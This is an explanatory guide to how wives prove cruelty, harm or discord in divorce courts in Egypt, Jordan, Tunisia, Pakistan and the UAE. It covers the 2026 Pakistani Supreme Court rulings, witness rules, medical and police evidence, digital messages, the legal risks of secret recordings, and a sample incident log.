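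One of the study's authors works for the Department of the Chief Islamic Justice. The study analyses texts and rulings but doesn't count cases, so it can show that a Jordanian judge may believe a wife who has no eyewitness, but not how often judges do. The study also recommends bringing the requirements for husbands and wives closer together. The aim is to keep verification flexible and spare the wife a heavy burden of proof, while protecting the husband's right to defend himself.

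### Pakistan's ruling of October 2026

Zainab Bibi and Iram Naz Begum each asked a Pakistani family court to dissolve her marriage for cruelty under the 1939 Act. Each also claimed maintenance, her dower and her dowry articles, the goods a bride brings to the marriage. According to *SC bars forced conversion of dissolution pleas into khula* (Abbasi, 2026), the courts found that neither had proved cruelty. Since reconciliation had failed, they dissolved both marriages by khula (the South Asian spelling of khul'), which neither woman had chosen, and ordered the women to return or surrender their dower.

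The News' *SC seeks CII opinion if marriage can be dissolved* (2026), a report of a hearing that February, lists the significant sums the courts had awarded Iram Naz: 10 tolas (about 117 grams) of gold as dower, dowry worth 200,000 rupees, and maintenance of 15,000 rupees a month. The Express Tribune's *Where law meets the ground reality* (2026), a comment by a practising lawyer who was apparently one of the advocates in the case, describes a wife whom the trial court told to hand back her gold. The lawyer says the court granted the divorce at the pre-trial stage, as soon as reconciliation failed. This seems inconsistent with a finding that she had failed to prove cruelty, because she would not yet have had a trial at which to prove it.

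At the February hearing, the judges disagreed about how much a wife's own word should count. Justice Malik Shahzad Ahmed Khan thought it sufficient and asked where a woman whose husband beats her at home is supposed to find witnesses. Another judge insisted on evidence, and Justice Shahid Waheed pointed out that the husband's dignity was also at stake. The court asked the Council of Islamic Ideology, the country's top religious advisory body, for its opinion on other possible grounds. A separate Supreme Court judgment, which The News reported in May, let a wife in this position choose either to have her claim dismissed and stay married or to take khula and face its financial terms.

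Nukta's *Pakistan’s top religious body deems Supreme Court ruling on first wife’s right* reports that the Council had condemned an October 2024 ruling as "un-Islamic" for letting a first wife dissolve her marriage if her husband married again without permission. But the Council supported the judges on discord, advising that Muslim law recognises shiqaq where there is a serious breach, the spouses can no longer live together in accordance with the purposes of marriage, neither can fairly be blamed alone, and reconciliation has failed.

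In October, a five-member bench under Justice Waheed ruled for the two women on the main point. Three of the judges were new to the case, and Justice Khan was no longer among them. Section 2(ix) of the 1939 Act allows dissolution on any other ground that Muslim law recognises as valid, and the court held that shiqaq can be such a ground. The rupture must be genuine, serious and continuing, and so deep that the couple can no longer realistically fulfil the essential purposes of marriage. Meaningful efforts at reconciliation must also have failed. Pakistan Times' *Supreme Court rules khula requires wife's clear and voluntary consent* adds that minor disputes, differences in temperament or a temporary separation do not meet the test by themselves.

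The judges left both women divorced but changed the legal basis from khula to shiqaq. They set aside the orders to return or waive the dower, which section 5 of the Act protects when a court dissolves a marriage under the Act. They did not change the decisions on maintenance and dowry articles. They also warned courts not to label a husband an oppressor without evidence of cruelty, so the women kept their dower but got no finding that their husbands had mistreated them.

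The change is important for a wife who cannot prove cruelty and cannot afford to repay her dower, but it is narrower than the "safe exit" described by the Express Tribune's lawyer. She still has to show a lasting rupture. Trial judges will decide what counts as one, and the lawyer says most of them are unfamiliar with the term. The Council's condition about blame could also cause trouble, because a wife who sues for cruelty blames her husband alone, and he might argue that her own pleadings rule out shared fault. Abbasi's summary of the court's test does not include this condition, which suggests that she can plead cruelty first and discord as a fallback.

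The lawyer in the Express Tribune quotes the verse on arbitrators, but none of the press accounts reports that the court required arbitrators or allowed a deduction for the wife's share of the blame. They describe a dissolution that does not depend on her giving up her dower. If lower courts apply the ruling that way, a Pakistani wife whose marriage ends for discord will keep her dower, which arbitrators using al-Mawwaq's formula could have halved.

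### The pressure to reconcile

Arbitration can be dangerous for a woman whose husband is violent. Each attempt at reconciliation sends her back to negotiate with the man she is trying to leave, often in front of relatives who want the marriage to last. In Jordan she goes through the reconciliation office, the judge's own efforts, a month in which her husband is supposed to improve, and then the arbitrators, one of whom will probably be his relative. The Cairo judges Lindbekk observed were still willing to condone a beating while trying to reconcile a couple.

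Families sometimes press women to drop suits they have already filed, but this pressure is hard to measure because women also cancel for other reasons. Sonneveld obtained figures from an Egyptian women's organisation on khul' suits in two northern governorates in the early 2000s. Wives cancelled 20 of 72 suits in Qalyubiya and 43 of 196 in Gharbiya. Some had given in to relatives. Others had used the suit as a threat and stopped once the husband began paying maintenance or agreed to a talaq, and some cancelled because of a procedural mistake.

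Arabyat and Shammout see the delays as a safeguard for the wife and would give the reconciliation offices more power. They do not consider what a month's adjournment means for a woman who still lives with a man who beats her. A better argument for arbitration is that a wife without witnesses may do badly in a trial about harm, whereas two arbitrators can talk to both families and form a view of what has been going on. If she has a relative who believes her, the family's involvement may even help her.

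That argument applies only while the facts are in doubt. Once a wife has proved that her husband beats her, the arbitrators have nothing left to find out, and making her go through arbitration only adds risk. The Maliki manuals made the same distinction, and Kuwait's legislators moved towards it in 2004. Morocco's six-month limit protects her differently, by restricting how long anyone can keep urging her to return.

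Pakistan's judges have made failed reconciliation part of the test for discord. They asked for "meaningful" efforts to reconcile, but it is unclear from reports of the ruling whether a wife who refuses to sit in a room with a violent husband has made such an effort.

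## Witnesses and the standard of proof

Under the classical rule, a wife who accuses her husband of harm needs two men, or one man and two women, to confirm it. Her own account does not count towards this number because she is the claimant. Arabyat and Shammout trace the demand for evidence to a saying of the Prophet that if people were given whatever they claimed, some would claim the lives and property of others. They also quote al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century jurist, who held that a judge does nothing wrong when someone loses a right for lack of evidence. In disputes about what happens inside a home, the wife will often be the one who loses a right this way.

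Most jurists limited a judge to the kinds of proof they found in the religious texts, but a minority, including Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim in the fourteenth century, let him rely on anything that convinced him. Courts today still differ in much the same way, and which approach a court takes can matter more to a wife than how her country defines harm.

### Where the number still counts

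Egypt combined a Maliki ground for divorce with Hanafi rules of evidence. Its Court of Cassation reasoned in 1979 that the legislators had borrowed divorce for harm from Maliki doctrine without making any rule about how to prove it, so judges had to go back to the prevailing Hanafi opinion. That meant two men, or one man and two women. A ruling of 1984 excluded hearsay, even though courts accepted it in some other matters. Dupret (2005), in *The Practice of Judging*, describes a court in Giza relying on both rulings in a divorce case from the 1980s. (In his translation the excluded evidence is "oral testimony", but the same court heard four witnesses in person, so the phrase must mean hearsay.)

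The rulings are old, but their reasoning still had a basis in statute when Dupret wrote. Egypt's procedural law of 2000 requires judges to apply the prevailing Hanafi opinion where no statute covers a point. Lindbekk's work on the Cairo family courts suggests that having an eyewitness was still the surest way to win between 2008 and 2013.

Jordan requires the same number of witnesses under Article 127 of its 2019 law but lets them testify to what is commonly known. In Tunisia a wife can use any form of proof, at least in theory, and Pakistan's Supreme Court has told family courts to weigh probabilities. A Moroccan wife who files for discord does not need witnesses to harm.

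A wife's relatives may be the only people who have seen her injuries. The traditional Hanafi rule bars parents from testifying for their children and children for their parents, but a brother or sister can testify. Under that rule, the couple's children, who may be the only other people in the house, cannot testify for their mother. Procedural codes may set different limits, so she needs to check the rule where she lives. A judge can admit a relative's testimony but give it little weight. In Giza, the judge began each examination by asking how the witness was connected to the couple or the case.

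### Eyewitnesses and repute

The Mejelle, the nineteenth-century Ottoman civil code, generally required witnesses to have perceived for themselves what they described. Jordan's legislators made an exception for discord and harm in a marriage. Article 127 allows hearsay by repute (*tasamu'*), which is testimony about what is well known in the couple's circle. The Maliki jurists who defended this kind of testimony argued that witnesses do not live with the couple, so reports are all they have.

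A report of harm must be widespread among the women, servants and neighbours around the couple, so a secret that the wife told one friend would not qualify. Witnesses must also describe the harm. "He mistreats her" is too vague, because the witness might mean something that the classical texts do not count as harm, such as the husband keeping his wife from the public baths or from outings, or punishing her for neglecting her prayers.

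The number of these witnesses a judge needs is less clear. The number in Article 127 seems to apply, but Arabyat and Shammout write that testimony by repute does not require a fixed number and that the judge decides whether it convinces him, given how weak this kind of knowledge is. They also think he can rely on women alone for matters that only women are likely to know. They cite Ibn Farhun, a fourteenth-century Maliki judge, who would have granted a divorce on the word of upright women, or of men who had heard it from women. The wording they quote from Article 127 has no such exception. A wife whose witnesses are all women would therefore depend on the judge's freedom to verify her claim by other means.

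### Admissions and oaths

If a husband admits something in court, his wife no longer needs witnesses to prove it. In a Pakistani case that Aaj TV reported in Urdu, Naila Javed sued for cruelty, but the family court dissolved her marriage by khula and made her give up her unpaid dower. Her husband had remarried during the case, and he admitted doing so without her permission or the arbitration council's approval, which Pakistani law requires. The Supreme Court dissolved the marriage for cruelty instead and ordered him to pay the 1.2 million rupees he still owed in dower. The judges also counted as cruelty his failure to maintain her and the attacks on her character during cross-examination, so part of her proof came from how his side conducted the trial.

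The anthropologist Sarah Vincent-Grosso studied divorce files at a court in Ben Arous, near Tunis, in 2007 and 2008, for a chapter of *Family Law in Islam* (Voorhoeve 2012). Judges there treated what either spouse said on the record at a reconciliation session as binding, and most litigants knew not to incriminate themselves.

A wife can damage her own case in the same way. One Tunisian husband relied on his wife's alleged statements to two judges that she had left home of her own accord. Her lawyer answered that the husband had pressed her to say so while she still hoped to save the marriage. The statements did her little harm, as the court awarded her 5,000 dinars, ten times his monthly salary, and a monthly pension. But a frightened woman who says she "just left" could be giving her husband the evidence he needs. Another Tunisian judge told Vincent-Grosso that he would grant a divorce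 for the wife's abandonment of the home only if she herself told him she had left for no reason.

Under the general rule, the claimant brings evidence, and if there is none, the person who denies the claim swears an oath. Jurists disagree about what happens if he refuses. In general, the Hanafis let the judge rule against him, while the Malikis and Shafi'is turn the oath back to the claimant. A wife would be unwise to rely on the oath, since a husband who is willing to lie can swear it. Arabyat and Shammout do not list the oath among the ways a Jordanian judge verifies a wife's claim.

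### What judges did with testimony in Giza and Ben Arous

The wife in the Giza case worked at a post office. A man who worked nearby testified that for nearly two years he had heard her husband insult her outside the post office, and that she had broken down at work. A neighbour had also heard the insults and had seen the husband hit her more than once outside their home. Both witnesses had heard the insults, though only one had seen any blows, and the court held that she had proved harm. It also accepted her claim that her husband was impotent, although the court's doctor had said only that this was likely.

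The husband's two witnesses denied nearly everything. One said that the husband had lived in his house for a year and eight months and that the couple had never had even a misunderstanding, but then added that a policeman had come and locked the husband up. The other, a neighbour, said that the husband had not hit or insulted his wife "except once", when a policeman took them both away for a reason he did not know.

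The judge left both men out of his reasoning without explaining why. Dupret suspects that the judge noticed the contradiction between a peaceful marriage and a visit from the police. That is plausible, but the judgment does not confirm it.

Egyptian judges also compare the testimony with the wife's petition. Under Court of Cassation rulings from the early 1980s, witnesses can use different words from hers and need not confirm all of her claim, but they cannot contradict it. Truthful witnesses can still prove the wrong thing, as the husband's did in the 2023 case from the United Arab Emirates.

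The transcript may not record a witness's own words. In the Giza file, all four statements use the same formula to refer to the couple's "legal marriage contract", and Dupret infers from this that the judge and his clerk had partly rewritten the testimony. Similar wording in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that witnesses rehearsed together.

In Ben Arous, witnesses played almost no part. Two or more people could make a written statement in court or before a notary, but Vincent-Grosso found this extremely rare. Neighbours sometimes stepped in to settle a quarrel but did not want to deal with the police or a court. The neighbours of a woman she calls Saida gave her odd jobs, looked after her small son and saw how badly she was living, but nobody ever suggested that they might testify.

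The judge in Ben Arous preferred to rely on other courts' judgments. Of 51 files on divorce for harm, the court accepted 16 and rejected 20, while the remaining couples reconciled or changed to another kind of divorce. All 13 wives who won had at least one other court case on file, and nine of them had a final judgment. None of the eight wives who lost had any other judgment. In three of the successful cases, the other proceedings concerned domestic violence and had not finished. Vincent-Grosso's impression is that the court wanted to get these women out of immediate danger. The numbers are small and come from one court almost two decades ago, but they show that a rule allowing "all means of proof" may do little for a woman whose only evidence is her neighbours' testimony.

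Tunisian wives had a much easier time when the burden of proof was on the husband. A wife whose husband was allegedly not supporting her could start a maintenance case with a verbal complaint and her marriage contract. One judge explained that a wife could not prove non-payment, so the husband had to prove that he had paid. The judge put the wife's chance of success at 90 percent. If the husband then ignored the maintenance order, he could go to prison, and she could use that judgment to support a divorce for harm. For some women, non-payment was therefore easier to prove than the violence that had driven them to court.

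### Pakistan's ruling of May 2026

Selab Akhtar married Quwat Khan in Swat on 19 September 2016, with a dower of 30 tolas (about 350 grams) of gold. She sued for divorce 19 days later, alleging that her husband and his family had humiliated and mentally tortured her and thrown her out of the house. The lower courts found that she had not proved cruelty, dissolved the marriage by khula and denied her the full dower and past maintenance.

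In her appeal, the Supreme Court explained what a wife has to prove. Dawn's *SC rules against khula sans wife's explicit consent* (2026) reports that the judges criticised lower courts for demanding independent eyewitnesses to abuse, a police report (FIR) of confinement, or a medical certificate for every assault. They reasoned that married life takes place inside the home, where a woman can seldom find an independent witness to her humiliation. They told family courts to apply the ordinary civil standard, the "preponderance of probabilities". A judge looks at how the spouses behaved, the surrounding circumstances and the consistency of each version, then decides which account is more likely to be true. A judge who thinks it 60 percent likely that the husband beat his wife should rule for her, although no criminal court could convict the husband on that basis.

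The standard was not new. In its summary of what appears to be the earlier case of Seema Hanif Khan, LEAP Pakistan reports that family courts must assess claims under the 1939 Act on the balance of probabilities. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Decolonial Jurisprudence in Making* reports that the wife in that case established cruelty, including psychological abuse, and two other grounds.

Selab Akhtar still failed to prove cruelty. The News' *Humiliation, coercive control also constitute cruelty, rules SC* (2026) reports that the judges noted the couple had been together for only a few days before the litigation began. They accepted that cruelty can happen in so short a time and that it includes coercive control and emotional abuse, but held that her evidence did not meet even the civil standard. They added that an accusation of cruelty stigmatises the husband, so a court cannot accept it "upon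 bare assertion alone". They found no misreading of the evidence that would justify overturning the lower courts.

Neither newspaper describes her evidence, so it is hard to tell how close she came to proving cruelty. The judges said that lower courts often demand too much, yet they let the lower courts' findings against her stand. Even if the trial judge had held her to the wrong standard, the ruling did not give her a new hearing on the facts. It sent her back only to choose between khula and the failure of her cruelty claim.

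Other Pakistani cases suggest what a wife needs beyond an assertion. The Friday Times (2022) reports that in Tayyeba Ambareen's case, the Supreme Court noted the family court's finding that she had proved cruelty by describing many incidents, and that cross-examination had not disproved her evidence. The Lahore High Court went further in July 2026, when it rejected a husband's challenge to an order that he pay his former wife's dower. *Lahore High Court issues key ruling on Haq Mehr after khula* (Mallick, 2026) reports that the court held a wife's reliable testimony is enough to prove cruelty. Samaa TV's *Divorce doesn't automatically end wife's haq mehr rights* reports more cautiously that such testimony may be enough "in appropriate circumstances".

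The cautious version fits better with the Supreme Court's ruling. In Pakistan a wife's own word can now prove her case, but she should expect to describe particular incidents in detail and consistently under questioning. If she fails, the same evidence may still show discord. The AZB's *Supreme Court Bars Courts from Converting Dissolution Pleas into Khula Without Consent* reports that it did so in the October 2026 ruling.

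### A neighbour, a sister and a colleague

Suppose a wife alleges that her husband beats her at home, and three people are willing to testify. A male neighbour heard screams through the wall on several nights. Her sister saw bruises on her arms the next morning. A woman who works with her has heard from other people that the husband is violent.

In Egypt, the neighbour can testify to the screams because he heard them himself, but he cannot say who hit whom. If he also heard the husband insulting her, he is a direct witness to verbal abuse, like the man who worked near the post office in Giza. The sister can describe the bruises, but she knows their cause only from the wife. The colleague's evidence is hearsay, which the 1984 ruling excludes. This leaves the wife with one man and one woman instead of one man and two women, and neither saw a blow. A judge who follows these rulings would probably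 find the harm unproven. A second man who had heard the husband's insults would help her far more than several more colleagues who had heard the rumour.

In Jordan, the same three witnesses might be enough. The colleague can testify if the husband's violence is common knowledge among people who know the couple and she can say what he is known for doing. A rumour known only in the wife's office might not qualify, because the office may not be part of the couple's circle. The neighbour and the sister can testify to what they heard and saw themselves, and the judge can consider all this testimony together when he verifies the wife's claim. If he is satisfied, the case must still go through the reconciliation attempts and the arbitrators.

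The husband's lawyer will want to know where the rumour started. If everyone heard it from the wife, the colleague's testimony adds nothing to her own account, however many people have repeated the rumour. Jordan's rule helps a woman whose neighbours know about the abuse much more than one who has hidden it from everyone.

### Preparing a witness without coaching her

The judge in Giza wanted to know how each witness was connected to the couple or the case, what the witness had seen or heard, how long the husband's behaviour had gone on, which words he had used and how it had affected the wife. A lawyer, a relative or an AI assistant can help witnesses prepare by asking them the same questions and letting them answer in their own words. The helper can also put the incidents in order and ask witnesses to distinguish between what they saw, what they heard directly and what somebody told them.

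Helping a witness remember becomes coaching when the helper supplies the answers. Suppose a neighbour remembers hearing screams one night in Ramadan but not the date. The helper can ask what else happened that night and, if he remembers a power cut, look up when it was. The helper should not tell him that it was the fourteenth, or ask him to say that he saw a beating when he only heard one. The two-witness rule makes it especially tempting to ask for a false eyewitness account when the wife already has one eyewitness and needs only one more.

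A wife may also be tempted to coach a witness whose account differs from the petition. She should check her own memory and correct the petition if she was wrong, but she should not ask the witness to change her story. It is safer to take the witness's account before the witness reads the petition.

Witnesses should also prepare separately. Honest people often differ on small points, and Egyptian judges look for testimony that agrees in meaning with the petition, so a sister who cannot remember which arm was bruised can say so. If she invents an answer, she risks prosecution for false testimony and gives the husband's lawyer a reason to attack the rest of her testimony.

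## Medical reports, messages and recordings

A document can preserve what witnesses tend to forget, such as the date of a beating, the size of a bruise or the exact words of a threat. It also avoids the risk that a witness will lie out of loyalty to the wife, which matters because two Cairo judges told Lindbekk that all witnesses lie. The judges she studied still admitted testimony more often than any other evidence in cases of harm, so in Egypt a wife's documents usually support her witnesses rather than replace them. In all five countries that Trigiyatno and Sutrisno compared, a wife proves harm with whatever evidence procedural law generally allows, so she can't learn from the family code alone which documents a court accepts.

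### Medical reports

In Egypt, a government hospital is usually the best place to get a report. Baker McKenzie's *Prosecutorial considerations*, part of the law firm's guide to domestic violence law, explains that any form of evidence can support a criminal case there, but that an official report from a government hospital makes the case stronger. A private clinic's record can still show when a woman sought treatment and what the doctor found, but the husband can more easily suggest that she paid for a favourable report.

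A court can also appoint a forensic doctor, who examines people for legal cases and in Egypt works for the Ministry of Justice. In the Giza divorce case that Dupret studied, the wife said that her husband was impotent, and the court sent him for an examination. The doctor read the case file, summoned both spouses by registered letter, had them identify each other, examined the husband, and recorded his findings separately from his opinion. He found no physical cause and thought a psychological one likely, but warned that a clinical examination could not establish it. Neither spouse challenged the report, and the judge relied on it. This helped the wife, but an unchallenged remark that a woman's bruises "may be due to a fall" could do as much harm to her case. A wife or her lawyer should read the doctor's opinion before the next hearing.

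A useful report on an assault gives the date and time of the examination and the date on which the patient says the assault happened. The doctor marks each injury on a body diagram and records its size, shape and colour. The report should give the patient's account in her own words, including who she says hit her. It ends with the doctor's view of whether the injuries are consistent with that account. "Consistent" means only that the assault she describes could have caused them. Two round bruises on the inside of an upper arm are consistent with a hard grip, but a doctor may not be able to rule out other causes.

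Delay weakens a medical report. Bruises fade, and doctors cannot date them precisely by their colour, so an examination ten days after the injury may find nothing or leave its date uncertain. The husband can also use the gap to suggest that an accident at work or a quarrel with somebody else caused the injury. A woman who could not leave the house for a week should tell the doctor why, so that the explanation is on record from the start.

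Even a prompt and detailed medical report shows an injury without showing who caused it, because the doctor did not see the assault and the attacker's name comes from the patient. Lindbekk reports that Egyptian courts similarly treat testimony as incomplete when the witness saw the marks on a wife's face but did not see her husband hit her. The wife has to connect the injury to her husband through other evidence, perhaps a neighbour who heard him shouting that night or a message in which he apologises.

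A forensic report can confirm a woman's injuries without establishing what happened just before them, as in the case of Aya Adel. According to the Egyptian Center for Women's Rights' *Mohameek Newsletter* (2025), her husband was accused of pushing her from the sixth floor. The forensic report confirmed fractures of her skull and pelvis, along with older injuries that pointed to earlier abuse. The court convicted him of assault, which carries up to three years in prison, but acquitted him of inciting her to suicide, which carries up to fifteen. Witnesses had contradicted each other, and the judges had no conclusive evidence on the second charge.

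The severity of a woman's injuries can also decide a criminal case. The news site Al Manassa reports that Asmaa, an Egyptian woman, took a medical record from a public hospital to the police after a violent incident. The case lasted more than a year and a half and ended in her husband's acquittal. The court found that the assault had not caused a permanent disability or required more than 21 days of treatment, which Al Manassa describes as a threshold under Article 240 of the Penal Code. Many women's injuries would not meet this threshold, since a bruised face usually heals completely within three weeks. The threshold does not apply to divorce, so Asmaa's hospital record could still have helped her in a family court, although her husband could have cited his acquittal in response.

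Husbands also challenge the document itself. *Wife's victim report was forged, husband says* (Dajani) describes an appeal in Abu Dhabi in which a man accused of beating his wife claimed that she had fabricated a medical report to use in their divorce. Her sister worked in human resources at the Ministry of Health, and he argued that anyone there could have done the family a favour. His lawyer also asked how a general practitioner could know about psychological problems. The claim of forgery is easier to answer if the hospital keeps its own copy and can confirm it. The lawyer's objection is fair, and a wife who alleges psychological harm would do better with a report from a psychiatrist or clinical psychologist.

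It is hard to say how often medical evidence decides these cases, because Lindbekk describes what judges generally did and does not count the cases decided by a hospital report. Her finding about incomplete testimony suggests that in Cairo a report without an eyewitness was often not enough.

### When a doctor has to report

A woman who sees a doctor only to get a medical report may set off a criminal investigation. Article 5 of the UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (13) of 2024 on the Protection Against Domestic Violence* (2024) requires anyone who learns of domestic violence to report it promptly, including relatives, other members of the community, and people who provide health, education, social, psychological and sports services. They must report physical or sexual violence to the police. Under Article 22, failing to report carries a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 dirhams, as does making a false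 or malicious report.

Once a report arrives, the authorities must take these steps under Article 6:

1. They enter the incident in a register, with the name of whoever reported it.
2. They protect the victim, if necessary by placing her in a shelter or with a relative.
3. They hear both spouses and any witnesses, including children, and check what each has told them.
4. They send the victim to a healthcare facility if she needs one, and the facility prepares a medical report.
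5. They send the whole file to the public prosecutor at once, recommending either a criminal case or time for the couple to reconcile.

Within days, this can give a wife preparing for divorce official documents that she could not have put together alone. But her husband will learn of the complaint when the authorities hear his side, perhaps before she has anywhere to go. The authorities are not allowed to disclose who reported the violence unless judicial procedures require it, though he may guess if she has just come back from a clinic. Before the examination, she can ask what the doctor has to report and to whom.

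The duty to report also affects her witnesses. A neighbour in Dubai who heard her screams for months should have reported them, and the husband's lawyer may ask why the neighbour didn't. Fear of a fine may also make the neighbour less willing to testify.

Egypt, by contrast, has no specific law on domestic violence, so prosecutors use general offences such as beating and wounding, according to Baker McKenzie's *Special issues*. The police become involved if the victim or someone else calls them, and the National Council for Women can also report violations to the authorities.

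### Police files, convictions and protection orders

A police report proves that a woman complained on a certain date and records what she told the officer, but by itself it does not prove that her complaint was true. The date is what makes it useful, because a husband can hardly claim that she invented a beating to get a divorce if she reported it two years before she filed. Several reports over the years are stronger evidence than one, particularly in Jordan, where a judge can treat repeated complaints as a sign of discord.

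A conviction is much stronger, because a court has already decided that the husband committed the assault. The Tunisian judge at Ben Arous preferred this kind of proof. An acquittal does not prove that nothing happened, because the criminal court may have doubted who struck the blow or found, as in Asmaa's case, that the injury was not serious enough. A wife whose husband was acquitted should get the full judgment and read the reasons.

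Protection orders carry intermediate weight as evidence. In the UAE, the public prosecutor can issue one at the victim's request for up to 30 days and extend it twice. After that, a court can extend it for up to six months or until the judgment becomes final. The prosecutor can act before any trial, so the order shows that an official took the danger seriously, but it is not a finding of guilt. An order that a criminal court makes under Article 10 carries more weight because the court must first find evidence of domestic violence. The husband has seven days to appeal against either order. If he breaks it, he commits a separate offence, which may be easier to prove than the original violence because she only has to show that he did something the order prohibited, such as calling her or coming to the house.

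The same law defines domestic violence as conduct "exceeding the guardianship, authority or responsibility" that the offender holds. A husband could therefore argue that he stayed within his authority, much as Egyptian husbands rely on the right to discipline.

Within 14 days of a report, the UAE authorities offer the couple reconciliation if both agree and the act is not a felony, and the spouses sign an official record of the terms, which can later serve as evidence. A husband's promise to stop hitting his wife comes close to an admission, but a vague promise of mutual respect could later help him argue that they had quarrelled and made up, so she should read the wording before she signs. If he threatens her to make her withdraw the report, he can go to prison or be fined 10,000 to 50,000 dirhams.

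### Bank records

Financial records can help a wife show that her husband stopped paying maintenance. If he normally transferred 3,000 a month to her account and stopped in January, her bank statements from October to April will show the regular transfers and when they stopped. They won't show cash payments, and he may claim that he gave her cash every Friday. Rent arrears, unpaid school fees and a loan from her brother make that harder to believe. She needs less evidence in a court like the one at Ben Arous, where the husband has to prove that he paid.

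Her own records can also show what she contributed to the marriage. Article 51 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law of 2024 On the Issuance of the Personal Status Law* (2024) keeps the spouses' property separate but lets a spouse who helped to build a house or develop property claim a share. A wife who paid the builder should keep the transfer receipts. The same article forbids the husband to dispose of her property without her consent, so bank statements showing that he emptied her account could support a claim of financial harm.

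All of this concerns accounts in her own name. She should ask the court or her lawyer to obtain her husband's statements rather than log in to his bank account herself.

### Photographs and messages

A photograph of a bruise has the same limits as a medical report, without a doctor's findings to support it. Photographs are most useful for recording the injury in the hours before an examination and in the days after it, as the bruise darkens. One picture should show the woman's face along with the bruise, so that nobody can claim the injury is someone else's, and a close-up should include a ruler or coin for scale. A sister who takes the pictures can later testify to when and where she took them. The original file is worth keeping because it usually contains the date and time, which messaging apps often remove.

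Unlike a medical report, a message comes from the husband himself. "I'm sorry about your arm" connects him to an injury that the doctor could only describe, and a string of insults can be the harm itself. Arab News reports a Sharjah case in which a man left home after an argument and sent his wife of more than 20 years a series of abusive WhatsApp messages. She complained, and the court fined him 5,000 dirhams under the cybercrime law. Prosecutors appealed, and the appeal court also ordered his deportation. A wife may want to consider that possibility before she goes to the police, because collecting maintenance from a man in another country may be harder.

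To rely on a message, a woman must authenticate it by showing that it is what she claims. Her husband may argue that the number isn't his, that someone else used his phone, or that she deleted her own half of the exchange. Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2021) describes a case in Abu Dhabi in which a wife accused her husband of getting into her Instagram and Microsoft accounts and changing the passwords. The first court fined him. On appeal, his lawyer argued that there was no technical evidence against him and that she was relying on his having obtained a replacement for her phone number, which was registered in his name and linked to her account. A husband could similarly argue that having access to a phone the whole family uses doesn't prove he sent a message from it.

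A screenshot is the weakest evidence of a message because anyone can edit one. Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law (No. 175) gives digital evidence the same weight as physical evidence in criminal cases if it meets certain technical conditions, meant to ensure that nobody has altered it. A wife can't meet those conditions with a printout, but she can keep the material in a state an expert could examine. She should keep the phone that received the message and leave the conversation whole, including the parts that embarrass her. The screenshots she gives her lawyer should show the phone number and date, not just a contact name, since she could have typed any name.

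Tampering with evidence does not help a woman's case and can be a crime. Article 14 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) makes it an offence to forge an electronic document or knowingly use a forged one. If the document does not belong to a public body, the fine is 100,000 to 300,000 dirhams, with or without prison.

She can also be penalised for showing genuine messages to the wrong people. Gulf News' *Woman fined Dh2,000 for breaching privacy of her husband* reports that a court fined a woman in Dubai who posted her husband's phone number and pictures of their chats on Instagram during their divorce. Under Article 44 of the 2021 law, the truth of the material is no defence if she published it to harm him.

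### Secret recordings and his phone

Article 44 covers much of what a frightened wife might do to get proof. It applies to anyone who uses technology to invade another person's private or family life without consent, including by recording conversations, taking or copying photographs, or tracking someone's location. The penalty is at least six months in prison, a fine of 150,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both. The offence requires an intention to invade privacy and does not apply where the law authorises the act. A wife could argue that she meant only to protect herself, but the article has no express exception for spouses or for people collecting evidence.

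UAE courts have repeatedly punished wives for taking evidence from their husbands' phones. In Ajman in 2016, a woman who suspected an affair used WhatsApp to send illicit photos from her husband's phone to her own as evidence. The Independent's *Wife faces deportation for looking at her husband's phone in UAE* reports that he went to the police, and that she was fined the equivalent of £28,000 and faced deportation. NZ Herald reports that a woman in Ras Al Khaimah was sentenced to three months in prison for looking through her husband's phone while he slept and copying its contents to another device. Khaleej Times reports that another court there fined a wife 3,000 dirhams for copying her husband's text messages, and sent the file to prosecutors so that they could question him and the woman he had been chatting with. The Ajman case came before the 2021 law, and some of the others may have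 too, so the amounts are a poor guide to what a court would impose now.

A wife can also end up owing her husband money. Ali, in *Court in UAE fines a woman Dh5,431 for spying*, describes a woman who moved photos and voice recordings from her husband's phone to her own and shared them with his mother. The civil court ordered her to pay him 5,431 dirhams in compensation, plus his legal expenses. (The husband had also sued her for divorce on the ground of harm, and lost because he could not prove it.)

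A wife prosecuted for reading her husband's messages may get no compensation even if she is acquitted. El Deeb (2022) reports that a husband accused his wife of obtaining his password and reading his WhatsApp conversations. A court convicted her in her absence and fined her 100,000 dirhams. The appeal court reduced the fine to 10,000 dirhams and awarded her husband 20,000 in provisional compensation. The Court of Cassation then acquitted her. She sued her husband and his sister, who had testified against her, for 150,000 dirhams and lost. The court held that he had used his legal right to complain, and that her acquittal did not mean he had lied.

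Egypt and Morocco have similar offences. Article 309 bis of Egypt's Penal Code provides for up to a year in prison for recording a private conversation, or photographing someone in a private place, without consent. In Morocco, Article 447-1 of the Penal Code sets a prison term of six months to three years for secretly recording private speech, and Article 447-3 raises the penalty if the offender is the victim's spouse. Morocco added both articles in 2018 through its law on violence against women. They protect a wife whose husband records her, but they apply equally to a wife who hides a phone to record his threats.

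For Egypt, Baker McKenzie lists video recordings and messages among the evidence that strengthens a criminal case, but a recording that helps to convict the husband can also put the woman who made it at legal risk. Footage from a shop's security camera, or a threat he sent to her phone, carries much less risk than a recording from a device hidden in the bedroom. If she has already made a secret recording, she should speak to a lawyer before she plays it to anyone, because Article 44 in the UAE also covers revealing a private conversation.

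### An incident log

Documents are of little use in a pile. An incident log is a dated list that connects each event to whatever supports it, so that a lawyer can see quickly what the wife can prove. Suppose a woman in Egypt keeps this one:

| When | What happened | Document | Who else knows, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, about 21:30 | He punched my left arm twice in the kitchen. | Public hospital report, 4 March, 09:10: two bruises, 3 cm and 4 cm | Male neighbour heard him shouting and me screaming |
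| 4 March, 07:50 | He texted: "You made me do it. Put ice on it." | Message on my phone | Nobody |
| March, whole month | He paid no maintenance. | Bank statements, October to March | My brother lent me money on 12 March |
| 19 April, evening, not sure of the time | He called me a whore on the stairs. | None | Male neighbour and his cousin both heard the words |
| 2 May, after lunch | He pushed me into the table. No mark. | Police complaint, same day | My sister saw me crying an hour later; she did not see the push |

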